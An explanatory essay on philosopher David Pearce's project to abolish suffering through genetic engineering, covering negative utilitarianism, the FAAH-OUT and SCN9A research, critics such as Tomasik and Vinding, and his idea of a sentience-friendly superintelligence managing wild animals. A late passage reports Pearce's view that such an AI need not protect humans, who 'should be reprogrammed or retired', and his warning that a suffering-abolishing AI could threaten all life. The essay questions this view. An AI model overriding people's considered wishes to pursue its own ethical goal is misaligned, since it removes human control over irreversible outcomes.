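# David Pearce's abolitionist project and sentience-friendly superintelligence

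## What Pearce proposes and the ethics behind it

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that people should use biotechnology to end suffering in humans and all other animals that can feel. His "abolitionist project" aims to end all involuntary suffering, from torture and depression to boredom, mainly through genetic engineering. Pearce wants to edit the genes behind mood and pain so that creatures are guided by differences between good states and better ones, which he calls "gradients of bliss". He left Oxford without a degree and publishes mostly on websites that he runs from Brighton. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

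Sentience is the capacity for experience, including pleasure and pain. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best human minds at nearly every mental task. Hedonic zero is the point where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and Pearce wants to abolish everything below it, from twinges of regret to cluster headaches. In an interview, *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019), he puts present human life on a rough scale from −10 to +10 and imagines descendants who live between +70 and +100, so that their worst hour would be far better than our best.

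### From the 1995 manifesto to the talks of 2026

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) set out how suffering could end, why it should, and when it will, and answered critics. He forecast that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eliminate suffering over the next thousand years or so, and that the world's last unpleasant experience would have a precise date. Two discoveries had persuaded him that this was realistic. As a teenager he read about the brain's pleasure centres, which James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 and which animals will stimulate for days without tiring. Later, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) suggested to him that molecular machines might one day extend the project to the oceans.

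In *David Pearce in Conversation with The Abolitionist Society* (2008), Pearce credits Lewis Mancini with the first scientifically literate programme for a world without suffering, and says he only rediscovered it, with variations. In *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world without pain*, Mancini (1990) started from an inherited disorder that weakens or removes the ability to feel pain, and took it as evidence that a painless life is possible. He then proposed that a mind with only degrees of pleasure could achieve everything adaptive that a mind with both pleasure and pain achieves. Pearce's whole plan depends on that hypothesis. Pearce gives priority to the genetic approach, but Mancini expected it to take thousands of years and put his hopes in a "brain pacemaker" that would stimulate deep parts of the brain through the skull.

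Pearce's later texts keep the goal but change the argument for it and the means of achieving it. *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restates the case for people who aren't utilitarians. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) adds superintelligence, which humans would grow into by rewriting their own genes with the help of narrow AI. *Blueprint for a Pan-Species Welfare State* (2025), a talk in Berkeley, gives AI the much larger job of watching over and caring for wild animals across the planet. Two months later, in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (2025), Pearce asked whether this duty of care extends to suffering life on other planets. His February 2026 talk, *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, covers what could go wrong and lists an AI bent on abolishing suffering among the possible threats to all life.

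### Why happiness comes first

Pearce sums up the transhumanist programme as three "supers": superintelligence, superlongevity (youthful life without a fixed limit) and superhappiness. Other transhumanists mostly care about the first two. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (July 2026), Pearce says superhappiness and the abolitionist project are "closest to my heart", for a reason he gave in the 2007 talk. Even if futurists got everything they ask for, with eternal youth, unlimited wealth, vast intelligence and perfect virtual reality, he sees no evidence that people would feel much better on average than hunter-gatherers did, unless somebody also changed the brain's reward system.

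Pearce argues from the hedonic set-point, the partly inherited level of mood around which each person fluctuates. Twin studies support its existence. He adds that suicide rates typically fall in wartime, and that people left quadriplegic by an accident are typically as happy six months later as they were before it.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim. Pearce admits that the claim is hard to prove without better brain scanning. Suicide rates, his substitute measure, reflect the most desperate people and are a poor guide to average mood. The set-point is only partly heritable, so circumstances may matter too, and he grants that prolonged, uncontrolled stress can lower it. If terrible conditions can lower mood permanently, then removing them ought to raise the average somewhat. But his ordering needs only the weaker premise that genes fix a good part of mood, because a society could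 then become rich, clever and ageless and still contain many miserable people.

Happiness can be the most important goal without being the first one to work on. *What is Transhumanism?*, a page of quotations from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), includes the remark that working directly on superlongevity and superhappiness may not be the best way to achieve them, because superintelligence could deliver both.

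### The moral argument of 2007

The argument in *The Abolitionist Project* runs in four steps.

1. Agony overrides everything else for whoever is in it. Someone who has just caught a hand in a door has no patience with talk of the finer things in life. Pearce counts psychological pain too, since it lies behind most suicides.
2. No person, place or moment is special. Science aims at a view from nowhere, and from there the sense that "I, here, now" matter most is a trick of perspective that evolution has played on us.
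3. Power brings responsibility. The suffering of two hundred years ago was terrible, but Pearce doubts that "immoral" is the word for it, because nobody could do much about it. Biotechnology removes that excuse.
4. So any suffering comparable to our own deserves the same urgency as our own pain or the pain of someone we love.

Pearce concludes that if one's own agony is wrong, then agony is "wrong for anyone, anywhere", including animals. He holds that a pig can suffer as much as a human toddler, and that the differences between them don't affect how much their suffering matters morally.

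The weak point is the move from "bad for me" to "bad for anyone". Physics doesn't single out any one body or moment, but a physical description doesn't contain any urgency either. Someone who takes the view from nowhere could conclude that every agony matters equally, or that no agony matters from that view and each one matters only to whoever suffers it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick pointed out that an egoist who claims only that his own happiness is good for him doesn't contradict himself, because the difference between one person and another is real.

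Pearce would dispute that last clause. In the 2019 interview he says that enduring selves are, strictly speaking, a fiction. One could argue that if no lasting self ties a person to the body that will wake up in his bed tomorrow, then his concern for tomorrow's toothache is already concern for something like another person, and it would be arbitrary not to extend it to others. But someone might accept the same premise and instead care less about tomorrow's toothache.

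Pearce's example of a hand on a hot stove doesn't settle the matter either. He offers it to sceptics who say that no "ought" follows from an "is". He is right that the pain makes the person who feels it pull away, whatever the rules of logic permit, but it doesn't give a bystander the same push.

A further claim would close the gap. Pearce argues at length in the 1995 manifesto, and repeats thirty years later, that badness is a real property of painful experience, much as redness is a property of some visual experience. In his view, if the badness is in the pain itself, it can't matter whose pain it is, and people miss this only because evolution gave them no access to anyone else's pain. The manifesto includes the obvious objection that finding a thing valuable doesn't make it so. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a guest essay for an online textbook, defends the related view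 that pleasure is the only thing with moral value, partly by examining how reliably the mental processes behind moral beliefs lead to truth. Still, Pearce's claim is a disputed theory about the nature of value, and the 2007 argument depends on it. Readers who don't already accept that theory can accept all of Pearce's physics without accepting the argument's conclusion.

Even if equal suffering is equally bad no matter who feels it, it doesn't follow that we must give everyone's suffering equal priority. A mother can agree that a stranger's child suffers just as much as her own and still think she owes her own child more. But Pearce's project doesn't need equal priority. He observes that most shoppers will choose free-range eggs if battery eggs are a penny cheaper, but that free-range sales drop sharply once the difference reaches twenty pence. He calls this weak benevolence. If technology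 makes it nearly free to relieve the suffering of strangers and animals, people need to care about it only a little. Whether relief ever costs that little depends on engineering and politics.

### Negative utilitarianism

Pearce's own ethics go well beyond weak benevolence. Classical utilitarians want to maximise the total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that minimising suffering is the overriding or only aim. Lexical negative utilitarians prefer the happier of two outcomes when both contain equal suffering.

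A classical utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, would prefer a world with 1,000,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering to a world with 10 units of happiness and no suffering, because the totals are 999,999 and 10. Every negative utilitarian of Pearce's kind would prefer the second world. The philosopher Toby Ord describes two milder versions of negative utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. In the weak form, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh it. In the threshold form, happiness can compensate for suffering up to some large amount, but not beyond it.

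In William Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce casually accepts the label "lexical" for his negative utilitarianism, saying that he learned only from Wikipedia that it applied to him. The label fits him loosely, because in the same answer he says that preventing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters ethically, which leaves happiness no moral role even as a tiebreaker. He was more careful in the manifesto, where he allowed that making happy people happier has value but did not call that value moral.

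Pearce's test case is Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose joy depends on the misery of one child in a basement. He says a negative utilitarian will always walk away, however large and joyful the city. He gave his fullest explanation in 1995, arguing that no amount of happiness in some beings can justify Auschwitz for others. He argues that people who disagree are usually feeling all right at the time, and that memory depends so heavily on mood that even those who have been through great pain can't recall how bad it was.

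Pearce feels that pain is more intense than pleasure. However, he also cites starving rats that won't cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate their own reward circuits, which suggests that the strongest pleasures can override a good deal of pain. His refusal to accept suffering in exchange for pleasure is a moral commitment, and it would stand even if the best pleasures were as intense as the worst pains.

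That makes cases of mild suffering harder for Pearce than Omelas. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the worst torture is only as bad as some very large number of headaches. If so, it says, it seems ad hoc to claim that beyond a certain point no added happiness could make up for a single headache. This objection is aimed at the view that the value of happiness has a ceiling. Pearce needs no ceiling, because he gives happiness no weight against suffering at all. But this means his principle would tell him to walk away from the joyful city even if it depended only on one child's mild headache, and far fewer people will agree with him about that than about Omelas.

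Pearce is a negative utilitarian, yet he often promises superhuman bliss rather than mild contentment just above zero. His reason is that negative utilitarians want to abolish disappointment too. If a proposed future leaves you even slightly let down, it causes some suffering, and, other things being equal, a negative utilitarian should prefer one that doesn't. This argument applies to people alive now but not to descendants who have lost the capacity for disappointment, since they would be no worse off at +1 than at +100. To justify bliss for them, Pearce needs either the tiebreaker or his practical point in the manifesto that flooding the mind with well-being is the most effective way to keep unpleasantness out.

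### Who else could support the project

Pearce would rather people judged the project without reference to negative utilitarianism. He told Joy that discussing this ethic distracts from the project and may harm it, because the conversation soon turns to whether the ethic favours ending all life, and most of the audience leaves. He thinks painless life should be no more controversial than painless surgery, which was itself once controversial. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Zurich outlawed anaesthesia on the ground that pain was God's punishment for the first sin.

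The separation is fair for the removal of suffering. A classical utilitarian has good reason to want that, and Pearce describes the project as Bentham plus biotechnology. He tells Buddhists that they already put suffering at the centre of their ethics, so they can hardly object in principle to a method that works. The method also doesn't require them to extinguish desire.

He finds Jews, Christians and Muslims harder to persuade. He argues that because they believe in an infinitely compassionate God, they can't consistently think that God wants less for living things than humans can imagine. He adds that the Bible contains no commandment against editing genes, and that Isaiah foretells a world without predators. Speaking to the Mormon Transhumanist Association in *Paradise-Engineering, Reprogramming the Biosphere*, he declined to debate theology. That was probably wise, since believers already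 hold that an infinitely compassionate God permits existing suffering, and whatever reason they give for that may also be a reason not to eliminate all of it.

Pearce tells pluralists, who value friendship, justice and art as well as relief from pain, that raising the set-point needn't change what anyone cares about. A person who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference while in a much better mood, and pursue existing projects with more energy. His slides of 2025 and February 2026 also assure religious traditionalists that they could keep their values and relationships. But in the July 2026 essay he writes that such reassurances, his "pitch to a conservative audience", are "just verbiage", because anyone who became superintelligent would change beyond recognition. He says a superhappy person who had lost every miserable memory would be "a different creature". Pluralists can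 still accept the early stages, in which medicine lifts depression and dulls chronic pain, but Pearce no longer guarantees that people would keep their values in the later ones.

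## Replacing suffering with gradients of well-being

Pearce sees three ways to end suffering: electrodes in the brain, better drugs, and changes to our genes. *The Abolitionist Project* presents them in order of how likely he thinks people are to accept them, starting with the least likely. He thinks a society could combine them, and he knows of no other way that would work.

### Electrodes, drugs and genes

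Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, usually through implanted electrodes. Its main attraction is that the pleasure doesn't fade. Pearce notes that stimulation is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes, and that it removes physical and mental pain, harms nobody else and uses few resources. He still rejects it. Wireheads, human or animal, lose interest in raising young, so people who refused the electrodes would soon replace them. And a person who feels wonderful regardless of events stops responding to them. When Vallinder (2011) interviewed him for the Swedish magazine Manniska Plus, Pearce warned that humanity might lock itself into such a state before it had explored anything better. He doesn't rule it out for the far future, when machines might do every dull or unpleasant job while people enjoyed uniform bliss. But he sees no ethical urgency in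 maximising happiness, and so no reason to hurry into something irreversible.

The drugs Pearce has in mind don't exist yet. They would keep someone alert, sociable and happy for life, and users would settle on a steady dose, as smokers do with nicotine, rather than needing more and more. He likes that people can easily reverse a drug's effects, but he objects that drugs treat only the symptoms and that hardly anyone would want to put every child on a cocktail of medicines from birth. Progress has also been slow. In a 2025 discussion with Joy, Pearce said that almost half of depressed patients on medication count as treatment-resistant, and that psychedelic therapy is too risky and unpredictable.

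The remaining option is to change our genes. Twin studies suggest that depression is strongly heritable. At the other extreme, a few people have what psychiatrists call a hyperthymic temperament. They are exceptionally happy nearly all the time, though their happiness still varies, and they tend to be energetic and productive rather than manic. Pearce would like to give everyone that temperament, then go further by adding extra copies of the genes responsible for it.

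Pearce's plan would keep the hedonic treadmill, the feedback in the nervous system that pulls mood back toward a set-point after good or bad news. Electrodes bypass this feedback, but Pearce would keep it and raise the set-point. Mood would still rise and fall, but around a higher level, like the temperature of a room after someone turns up the thermostat.

Pearce concedes that making everyone hyperthymic would be a gigantic experiment, but replies that all sexual reproduction is an experiment, since parents shuffle their genes and hope for the best. This reply is only partly convincing. Ordinary reproduction mostly shuffles variants that have already kept many generations alive, while a genome with several extra copies of mood genes would be new. The caution about irreversible steps that he applies to wireheading ought to apply to embryos too, since a child can't undo their genome the way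 an adult can stop taking a drug.

### What parents would choose

Pearce expects parents to carry out his plan piecemeal, through their own choices rather than on a philosopher's recommendation. If parents could choose a future child's mood, few would pick depression. Happy children are more fun to raise, and most parents in most cultures say they want their children to be happy. If enough parents chose this way, selection would begin to work against genes for anxiety and gloom. Pearce also expects the rich to have only a brief head start, citing mobile phones, which spread around the world much faster than radio or television had.

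He admits that this isn't a rigorous argument. A gene that raised mood might lower something else parents care about, such as caution. Parents can also only choose among variants they already carry, so embryo selection might make a population more cheerful without freeing anyone from suffering.

Going further would require gene editing, which has not advanced as forecast. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and he later went to prison for the work. Pearce told Joy that the reproductive revolution has been "stalled" since then, and that the old genomes will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents worldwide edit their children's genes. Parental preference could shift the average a long way, but it can't ensure that every parent chooses editing.

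### Signals without pain

Pearce argues that creatures could cope without pain as long as they could register differences between states, wherever those states lie on the scale from suffering to well-being. He is answering the natural worry that they couldn't cope, since pain exists because it was useful.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose feelings come in whole steps from −10 to +10. If all 21 levels are equally common, each feeling carries log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

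| Range of feeling | Levels | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to +10 | 21 | about 4.4 bits |
| +80 to +100 | 21 | about 4.4 bits |
| +96 to +100 | 5 | about 2.3 bits |
| always +100 | 1 | none |

Adding 90 to every feeling turns the first row into the second and preserves the differences between them. A burnt hand still ranks below a stubbed toe, and a stubbed toe below breakfast, though the burn now feels like +80. In the third row, 21 situations share five levels, so about four situations feel the same at each level and nobody can choose between them by feel. If people could sense steps of 0.2, the narrow band would hold 21 levels again, so the number of usable levels depends on how fine a difference a brain can detect. The last row is wireheading, where a burn and breakfast feel the same.

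Pearce is right that signals require differences between states but don't require pain. However, the calculation doesn't show whether a mild dip in well-being would do everything that pain does. Pain is very hard to ignore, and it interrupts people even when they are absorbed in something delightful. Bits measure how many states someone can tell apart, not how strongly each state holds her attention. Someone whose mood drops from +95 to +80 when she touches a hot stove might pull her hand away immediately, or she might still feel good enough to delay.

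Pearce told Vallinder that parents would presumably choose a low sensitivity to pain for their children until smart prostheses could take over pain's role as a warning. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the first generations of happier people would still feel some pain.

### Keeping one's tastes and values

Pearce claimed that a higher set-point needn't change what people care about. To illustrate this, he asked Vallinder to imagine a jazz lover and a techno lover who both undergo an enhancement. Afterwards, all music sounds better to them, and each one's favourite kind sounds unimaginably sublime. They would still disagree about jazz and techno, but both would be far happier.

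This keeps their rankings within music but may change how they rank music against other activities. If jazz becomes much more enjoyable while collecting the children from school becomes only slightly more so, a jazz lover may start to put listening to jazz ahead of collecting the children on time.

A safer enhancement would add the same amount to every experience, as in the table. Even that would change some choices, because the value of death would stay at zero. For example, suppose a climber has 10,000 days left to live, and her ordinary days are worth +2 and her climbing days +7 (the numbers are again invented). If she adds up her feelings, a climb gains her 5 and death loses her 20,000, so she should accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 4,000 per climb. If every experience is raised by 90, a climb still gains her 5, but death loses her 920,000, so she should accept a risk of no more than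 1 in 184,000. She could therefore reasonably give up climbing even if she loved mountains as much as ever.

Pearce thinks evolution left us with many preferences that we'd be better off without, especially for status and dominance. He would rather rewrite them and enlarge our capacity for empathy, though he treats these changes as optional.

### Jo Cameron and FAAH-OUT

Pearce's favourite living example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who at 66 had surgery on the base of her thumb. The operation is normally very painful afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) reports that she rated her pain at 0 out of 10. After a hip replacement the year before, she had rated it 0 every time except once, when she rated it 1. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires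 for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

Cameron has two genetic variants close together on chromosome 1. One is common and lies in FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a chemical the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters just beyond that gene, in a stretch the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four unrelated people. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and reports feeling less pain than most people, though more than she does. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and seem to feel pain normally. These findings fit the genetic explanation, but they come from one patient and three relatives.

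Later laboratory work much strengthened the evidence for part of the explanation. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) used CRISPR gene editing to make the same deletion in human kidney cells. Cells with the deletion on one of the two chromosomes produced about half the usual amount of FAAH's messenger RNA, the working copy from which a cell makes the enzyme. The deletion removes DNA that boosts FAAH and also lets chemical tags build up on the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches it on, and shut it down.

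Cameron's cheerfulness is harder to explain. The team compared her skin cells with those of four other women and found more than 1,100 genes whose activity differed at least twofold. One was BDNF, a growth factor that affects mood, which was ten times as active in her cells. But gene activity in the brain may differ from that in skin, and any one woman will differ from four others in many ways unrelated to FAAH. When the researchers gave mice a drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme, BDNF in one part of the brain rose by only about 25%.

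Cameron often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, and doctors found multiple scars on her arms and hands. Her hip had worn out badly without hurting, and she also has memory lapses. Her case neither refutes Pearce nor confirms the information argument, because she seems to miss the warning altogether rather than receive it in a pleasant form. It shows that a person can be happy and free of anxiety into old age, but it doesn't show that gradients of bliss can prevent injuries.

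### SCN9A

Mutations that disable both copies of the gene SCN9A are much more dangerous. The gene codes for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. In 2006, James Cox, who later worked on Cameron's case, and his colleagues traced the mutations through families in northern Pakistan. The affected children had bitten their own lips and tongues, and several had broken bones without feeling it. One boy, who used to perform in the street by putting knives through his arms, died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

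Pearce doesn't want that for anyone. He suggested to Vallinder that parents could pick SCN9A variants from the benign, less sensitive end of the range. It's doubtful that the gene controls pain sensitivity so simply. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies have no pain phenotype in UK Biobank* used a large database of British volunteers to examine 17 groups of mutations, in SCN9A and two related genes, that earlier studies had reported as causes of painful conditions. It found no significant link with chronic pain or painkiller use, either for these mutations or for having one disabled copy of a gene. Chronic pain isn't the same thing as sensitivity to a burn, so the result doesn't rule Pearce's variants out. But a mutation that appears to have a strong effect in the few families doctors study can have very little effect in most people who carry it.

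### From rare mutations to treatments

Drug companies began trying to block the FAAH enzyme long before anyone studied Cameron. Mikaeili and colleagues recount that none of the drugs has reached patients. One Pfizer drug failed to relieve knee arthritis, and another company's drug caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently because it affected other proteins.

Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, with Pearce as director of bioethics, to reproduce Cameron's condition in adults and in farm animals. It planned to offer people a reversible gene therapy at a clinic on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The company's early publicity described Cameron as free of frequent injuries, which the case report contradicts. In May 2026 the Far Out Initiative (2026), in *An Update*, abandoned the entire programme and explained why:

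- Pfizer's drug had raised anandamide about tenfold, far beyond Cameron's 70%, without relieving arthritis pain.
- Cameron's brain had developed under her mutations since before birth, and no change to an adult's chemistry could recreate that history.
- An amateur search of UK Biobank, which the blogger Scott Alexander had mentioned in a 2024 article about the company, had turned up several people with the same mutations and no unusual resistance to pain.
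- The method for delivering the therapy probably wouldn't have worked.

The arthritis trial tested a painkiller, so it provides little evidence about mood. The point about development is plausible but untested, and if it's correct, it favours editing embryos, though that wouldn't help adults alive now. The Biobank search is the most worrying for Pearce's own plan, because if Cameron's mutations do little for most people who have them, putting them into embryos would also do little. So far that evidence is informal and second-hand, and somebody should repeat the search properly.

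The company now hopes to aim focused ultrasound at four brain circuits to reduce chronic distress without impairing the response to real threats. It is asking donors for $100,000 to cover about a year. The plan looks more like the brain pacemaker Mancini imagined in 1990 than like Pearce's redesigned genomes.

Research on SCN9A has gone further. According to the 2025 review *CRISPR*, ordinary drugs and antibodies against Nav1.7, the sodium channel that SCN9A encodes, failed, but a version of CRISPR that reduces the gene's activity without cutting it reduced three kinds of pain in mice, with no side effects. Two of the scientists behind that approach co-founded Navega Therapeutics to move it toward clinical use (NIH, 2021).

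Sangamo Therapeutics is testing a similar treatment, ST-503, in people. Doctors inject a modified virus into the fluid around the spinal cord, and the virus delivers a protein that represses SCN9A. UC San Diego's *Safety and Tolerability Study of ST-503 for Refractory Pain* describes a double-blind trial with rising doses and a sham procedure for comparison. Sangamo (2026) had six sites ready in May. In June the company filed for bankruptcy, with offers to sell parts of its business to Eli Lilly and Astellas, according to Law360's *Gene Therapy Developer Sangamo Hits Ch. 11 With Sale Plans*. The trial's future is now uncertain. Sangamo's *Small Fiber Neuropathy (SFN)* describes ST-503 as a treatment for people whose lives chronic pain has taken over, not for acute pain. Even if it succeeds, it wouldn't raise anybody's set-point. Pearce told Joy that routine gene therapy for mood is "decades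 away at best".

### Could people who still suffer outcompete the rest?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, credits Pearce's manifesto with helping to make it his main moral concern. But Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, doubts that a world of bliss would last. Evolution produced creatures with both happiness and suffering, not creatures with gradients of bliss, and this may mean that suffering gives some competitive edge. If so, people who kept it could outperform and outbreed people who gave it up, unless a single world authority put a stop to the contest. (Tomasik puts even more weight on his forecast that machines will replace biological life within a few centuries.)

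Pearce can't dismiss this objection, because he used the same kind of argument against wireheading. He thinks happy people would pass the test. He argues that better mood strengthens motivation, while long spells of low mood lead to helplessness, and that happier people explore more and so are less likely to get stuck in a rut. One could add that natural selection can only modify existing traits, and that it shaped us in a world where an unnoticed wound could easily kill.

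Still, Pearce is comparing cheerful people with depressed ones, and cheerful people can suffer. The closest evidence on people who can't suffer comes from Cameron, who did well in a country with good hospitals, and the Pakistani children, who did badly.

If Tomasik is right, someone would have to enforce a world without suffering. Pearce told Joy that such a world could protect itself with multiple genetic safeguards. These might prevent a stray mutation from bringing suffering back, but they wouldn't stop a group that deliberately reintroduced it to gain an advantage. Stopping that group would require someone with the power to do so, which sounds much like Tomasik's world authority.

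### Whether the project should come first

In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding agrees with Pearce that minimising suffering is the overriding moral aim. But he doubts that the few people most devoted to that aim should spend their limited time and money on Pearce's project.

Vinding's first reason is that the main obstacle is a lack of human willingness. Ending factory farming would be technically straightforward, yet most people go on paying for it. Some studies also suggest that people who have suffered become more empathetic, so Vinding would rather that anyone editing human temperament start with compassion. Pearce largely agrees that the obstacles are social and political, but he thinks a serious ethical debate can begin only once people know what is technically possible.

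Who is right seems to depend on whether the suffering is human or animal. Millions of people in chronic pain would take a cure, and drug companies would sell them one, but the FAAH drugs didn't work. For humans, then, inadequate technology is still a large part of the problem. Vinding's diagnosis fits animals much better, although Pearce's example of egg buyers suggests that willingness depends on price, which technology can lower.

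Vinding cares more about his second reason, which concerns worst-case futures. He argues that people who want to reduce suffering should concentrate on the futures that would contain the most of it, just as a tax collector who wants revenue should concentrate on the rich. In those futures, suffering multiplies out of control. A future in which Pearce's project succeeds a century early is almost by definition not one of them. According to Vinding, Pearce accepts that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the top priority, but they disagree about whether promoting the abolitionist project is a good way to do it.

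Vinding has two replies to anyone who might argue that abolishing suffering on Earth would keep settlers from carrying it to other planets, just as eradicating smallpox means they can't carry that. First, smallpox was a much simpler target and had no function in the people it infected, whereas suffering evolved to serve a function, and removing it could have unintended effects on the mind. Second, even someone who worried only about smallpox in space should have spent spare money on something else, because governments were already paying for eradication.

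The second answer doesn't apply very well here. Governments and companies spend heavily on painkillers and antidepressants, but hardly anyone funds the abolition of suffering as such, and the Far Out Initiative is appealing for $100,000. The first answer is stronger, but it depends on whether a mild dip in bliss can make someone take her hand off the stove, which nobody has tested.

Vinding still thinks advocating the project does more good than the vast majority of things people could do. He says he might have stayed opposed to suffering-focused ethics if Pearce's promise of superhappiness hadn't slowly won him over.

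## What a sentience-friendly superintelligence would be and do

Parents may one day choose happier genes for their children, but nobody makes such choices for wild animals, so Pearce relies on AI to reach them. He disagrees with the usual view of what a very powerful AI should aim at.

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) uses "friendly AI" to mean sentience-friendly AI, which would promote the well-being of everything that can feel. Many people who worry about superintelligence ask how to make it "human-friendly", a phrase he suggests may one day sound as odd as "Aryan-friendly superintelligence". He imagines a world where the Nazis won the Second World War and their researchers warn one another about machines that might not favour Aryans. Those researchers care about too few people, and Pearce thinks ours make a similar mistake by leaving out animals.

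The comparison is an argument against an AI that gives animals no weight. It is a weaker argument against building a machine to do what people want, because such a machine would protect pigs as soon as people wanted it to. Pearce worries that people might never want this. He writes in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* that aiming at human-friendliness could "lock in" a bias toward our own species, and most people today pay for factory farming.

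Sentience-friendliness determines whose experience counts, but not what to do for those beings. It also gives humans no special protection. Pearce can't see why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise", and he told Joy that archaic humans "should be reprogrammed or retired". In his slides, he compares this more gently to adults wanting babies to turn into adults, which nobody calls killing babies. But a baby has no considered wish to stay a baby, so the comparison gives no reason to override the considered wish of an adult who refuses an upgrade.

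### A tool and a successor

Pearce expects digital AI to remain a tool. He thinks it feels nothing and never will. Pearce, in *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, puts large language models such as ChatGPT in the "zombie realm", a zombie being something that acts as if it had experiences but has none. The minds he hopes will eventually take charge are our own descendants, after people have rewritten their genes and extended their brains with the tool's help. He calls such a mind a full-spectrum superintelligence, because it would master subjective experience as well as formal reasoning. In 2012 Pearce gave six provisional criteria for it:

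1. It binds separate processes into whole objects and a single scene, and so runs an almost real-time model of its surroundings.
2. It has a self, at least from moment to moment, so that there is someone to be intelligent.
3. It can take other minds' perspectives, including tangled ones such as what she hopes he believes.
4. It can tell what matters from what is trivial.
5. It can explore and reason about many kinds of consciousness, from dreams and psychedelic states to whatever a bat feels when it echolocates.
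6. It has the mathematical, verbal and rule-following ability that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thought faster computers would clearly improve the abilities that IQ tests measure, and was much less sure about the rest.

Pearce describes a feedback loop between people and software. Programs would simulate genetic changes, people would adopt the promising ones, and the smarter people would write better programs. One of his examples shows how complicated this could get. Mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B learn faster, but they also seem to feel more pain. A person who made the same change might then add a low-pain variant of SCN9A, and each fix could have its own side effects. Proper human trials would take decades because people live so long. Pearce expects some people to go ahead without them, but he still thinks that changes passed down through generations would take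 hundreds or thousands of years to add up. Digital AI improves far faster, so the software would probably become very powerful long before our genetically enhanced successors existed to use it.

### AI as a keeper of wild animals

In his 2025 and 2026 talks, Pearce describes an AI-run welfare state for wild animals. Drones, satellites, sensors and eventually nanobots would monitor every cubic metre of the living world. Software would predict disease outbreaks, arrange veterinary care, settle conflicts between animals, and ensure that each animal had benign versions of genes such as SCN9A and FAAH-OUT. How much these variants help most carriers is still uncertain, even in humans.

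Keeping animals alive could lead to overpopulation. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life. If the population is steady, about two become breeding adults and the rest die first, many eaten or starved. If all of them lived, the pond would be full of frogs within a generation. So Pearce wants birth control to limit populations instead of starvation and predation. He suggests immunocontraception, a vaccine that makes an animal's own immune system prevent pregnancy, for animals such as elephants. For hundreds of thousands of other species, he suggests gene drives.

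An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A CRISPR gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If 1% of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect, harmless drive and the animals mate at random, the share of copies without the drive is squared every generation. It falls from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96, and is below 0.01 after nine generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%.

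A gene drive can spread a trait even if its carriers have somewhat fewer offspring. Pearce told Joy that this idea would have struck him as "biologically illiterate" in 1995. Gene drives could also reverse the order he once forecast, so that suffering ends first in small, fast-breeding sea creatures and last in humans.

Pearce would at first feed predators cultured meat and keep them apart from their prey. Later, he would edit their genes so that they could live on plants. This is a bigger job than his phrase "genetic tweaking" suggests. A cat, for example, gets taurine from meat because its body makes too little, so it would need a new metabolism, and it would also need new instincts. Former predators would then compete for plants with the animals they used to eat, so the AI would have to lower the fertility of all these animals again.

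Fertility control has a more serious ecological weakness. Frogs that produce only two young per pair have no margin for a hard winter or a new disease, so the AI would have to adjust their fertility constantly. Natural selection would also work against the edit. In a pond with plenty of food and no predators, a mutant frog that escaped the edit might leave hundreds of surviving offspring while its neighbours left two. This advantage would grow as the pond became safer. Pearce wants AI to tune the drives remotely, but it would also have to catch every mutant, in every species, for as long as the system lasted.

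Pearce expects "immense opposition" from ecologists, bioethicists and conservative members of the public, who will say that humans shouldn't play God. He replies that we already intervene massively in nature, so we can only choose whether to be callous gods or benevolent ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we currently leave nature alone, but it doesn't show that we would intervene competently. A well-meant intervention based on a misunderstanding of frogs, for example, could do more damage than ignoring them. Pearce's answer is to start with small artificial biospheres. This is a sensible first step, but he admits that they are still "wholly theoretical", and a gene drive that works as intended in an enclosed biosphere might not do so in an ocean.

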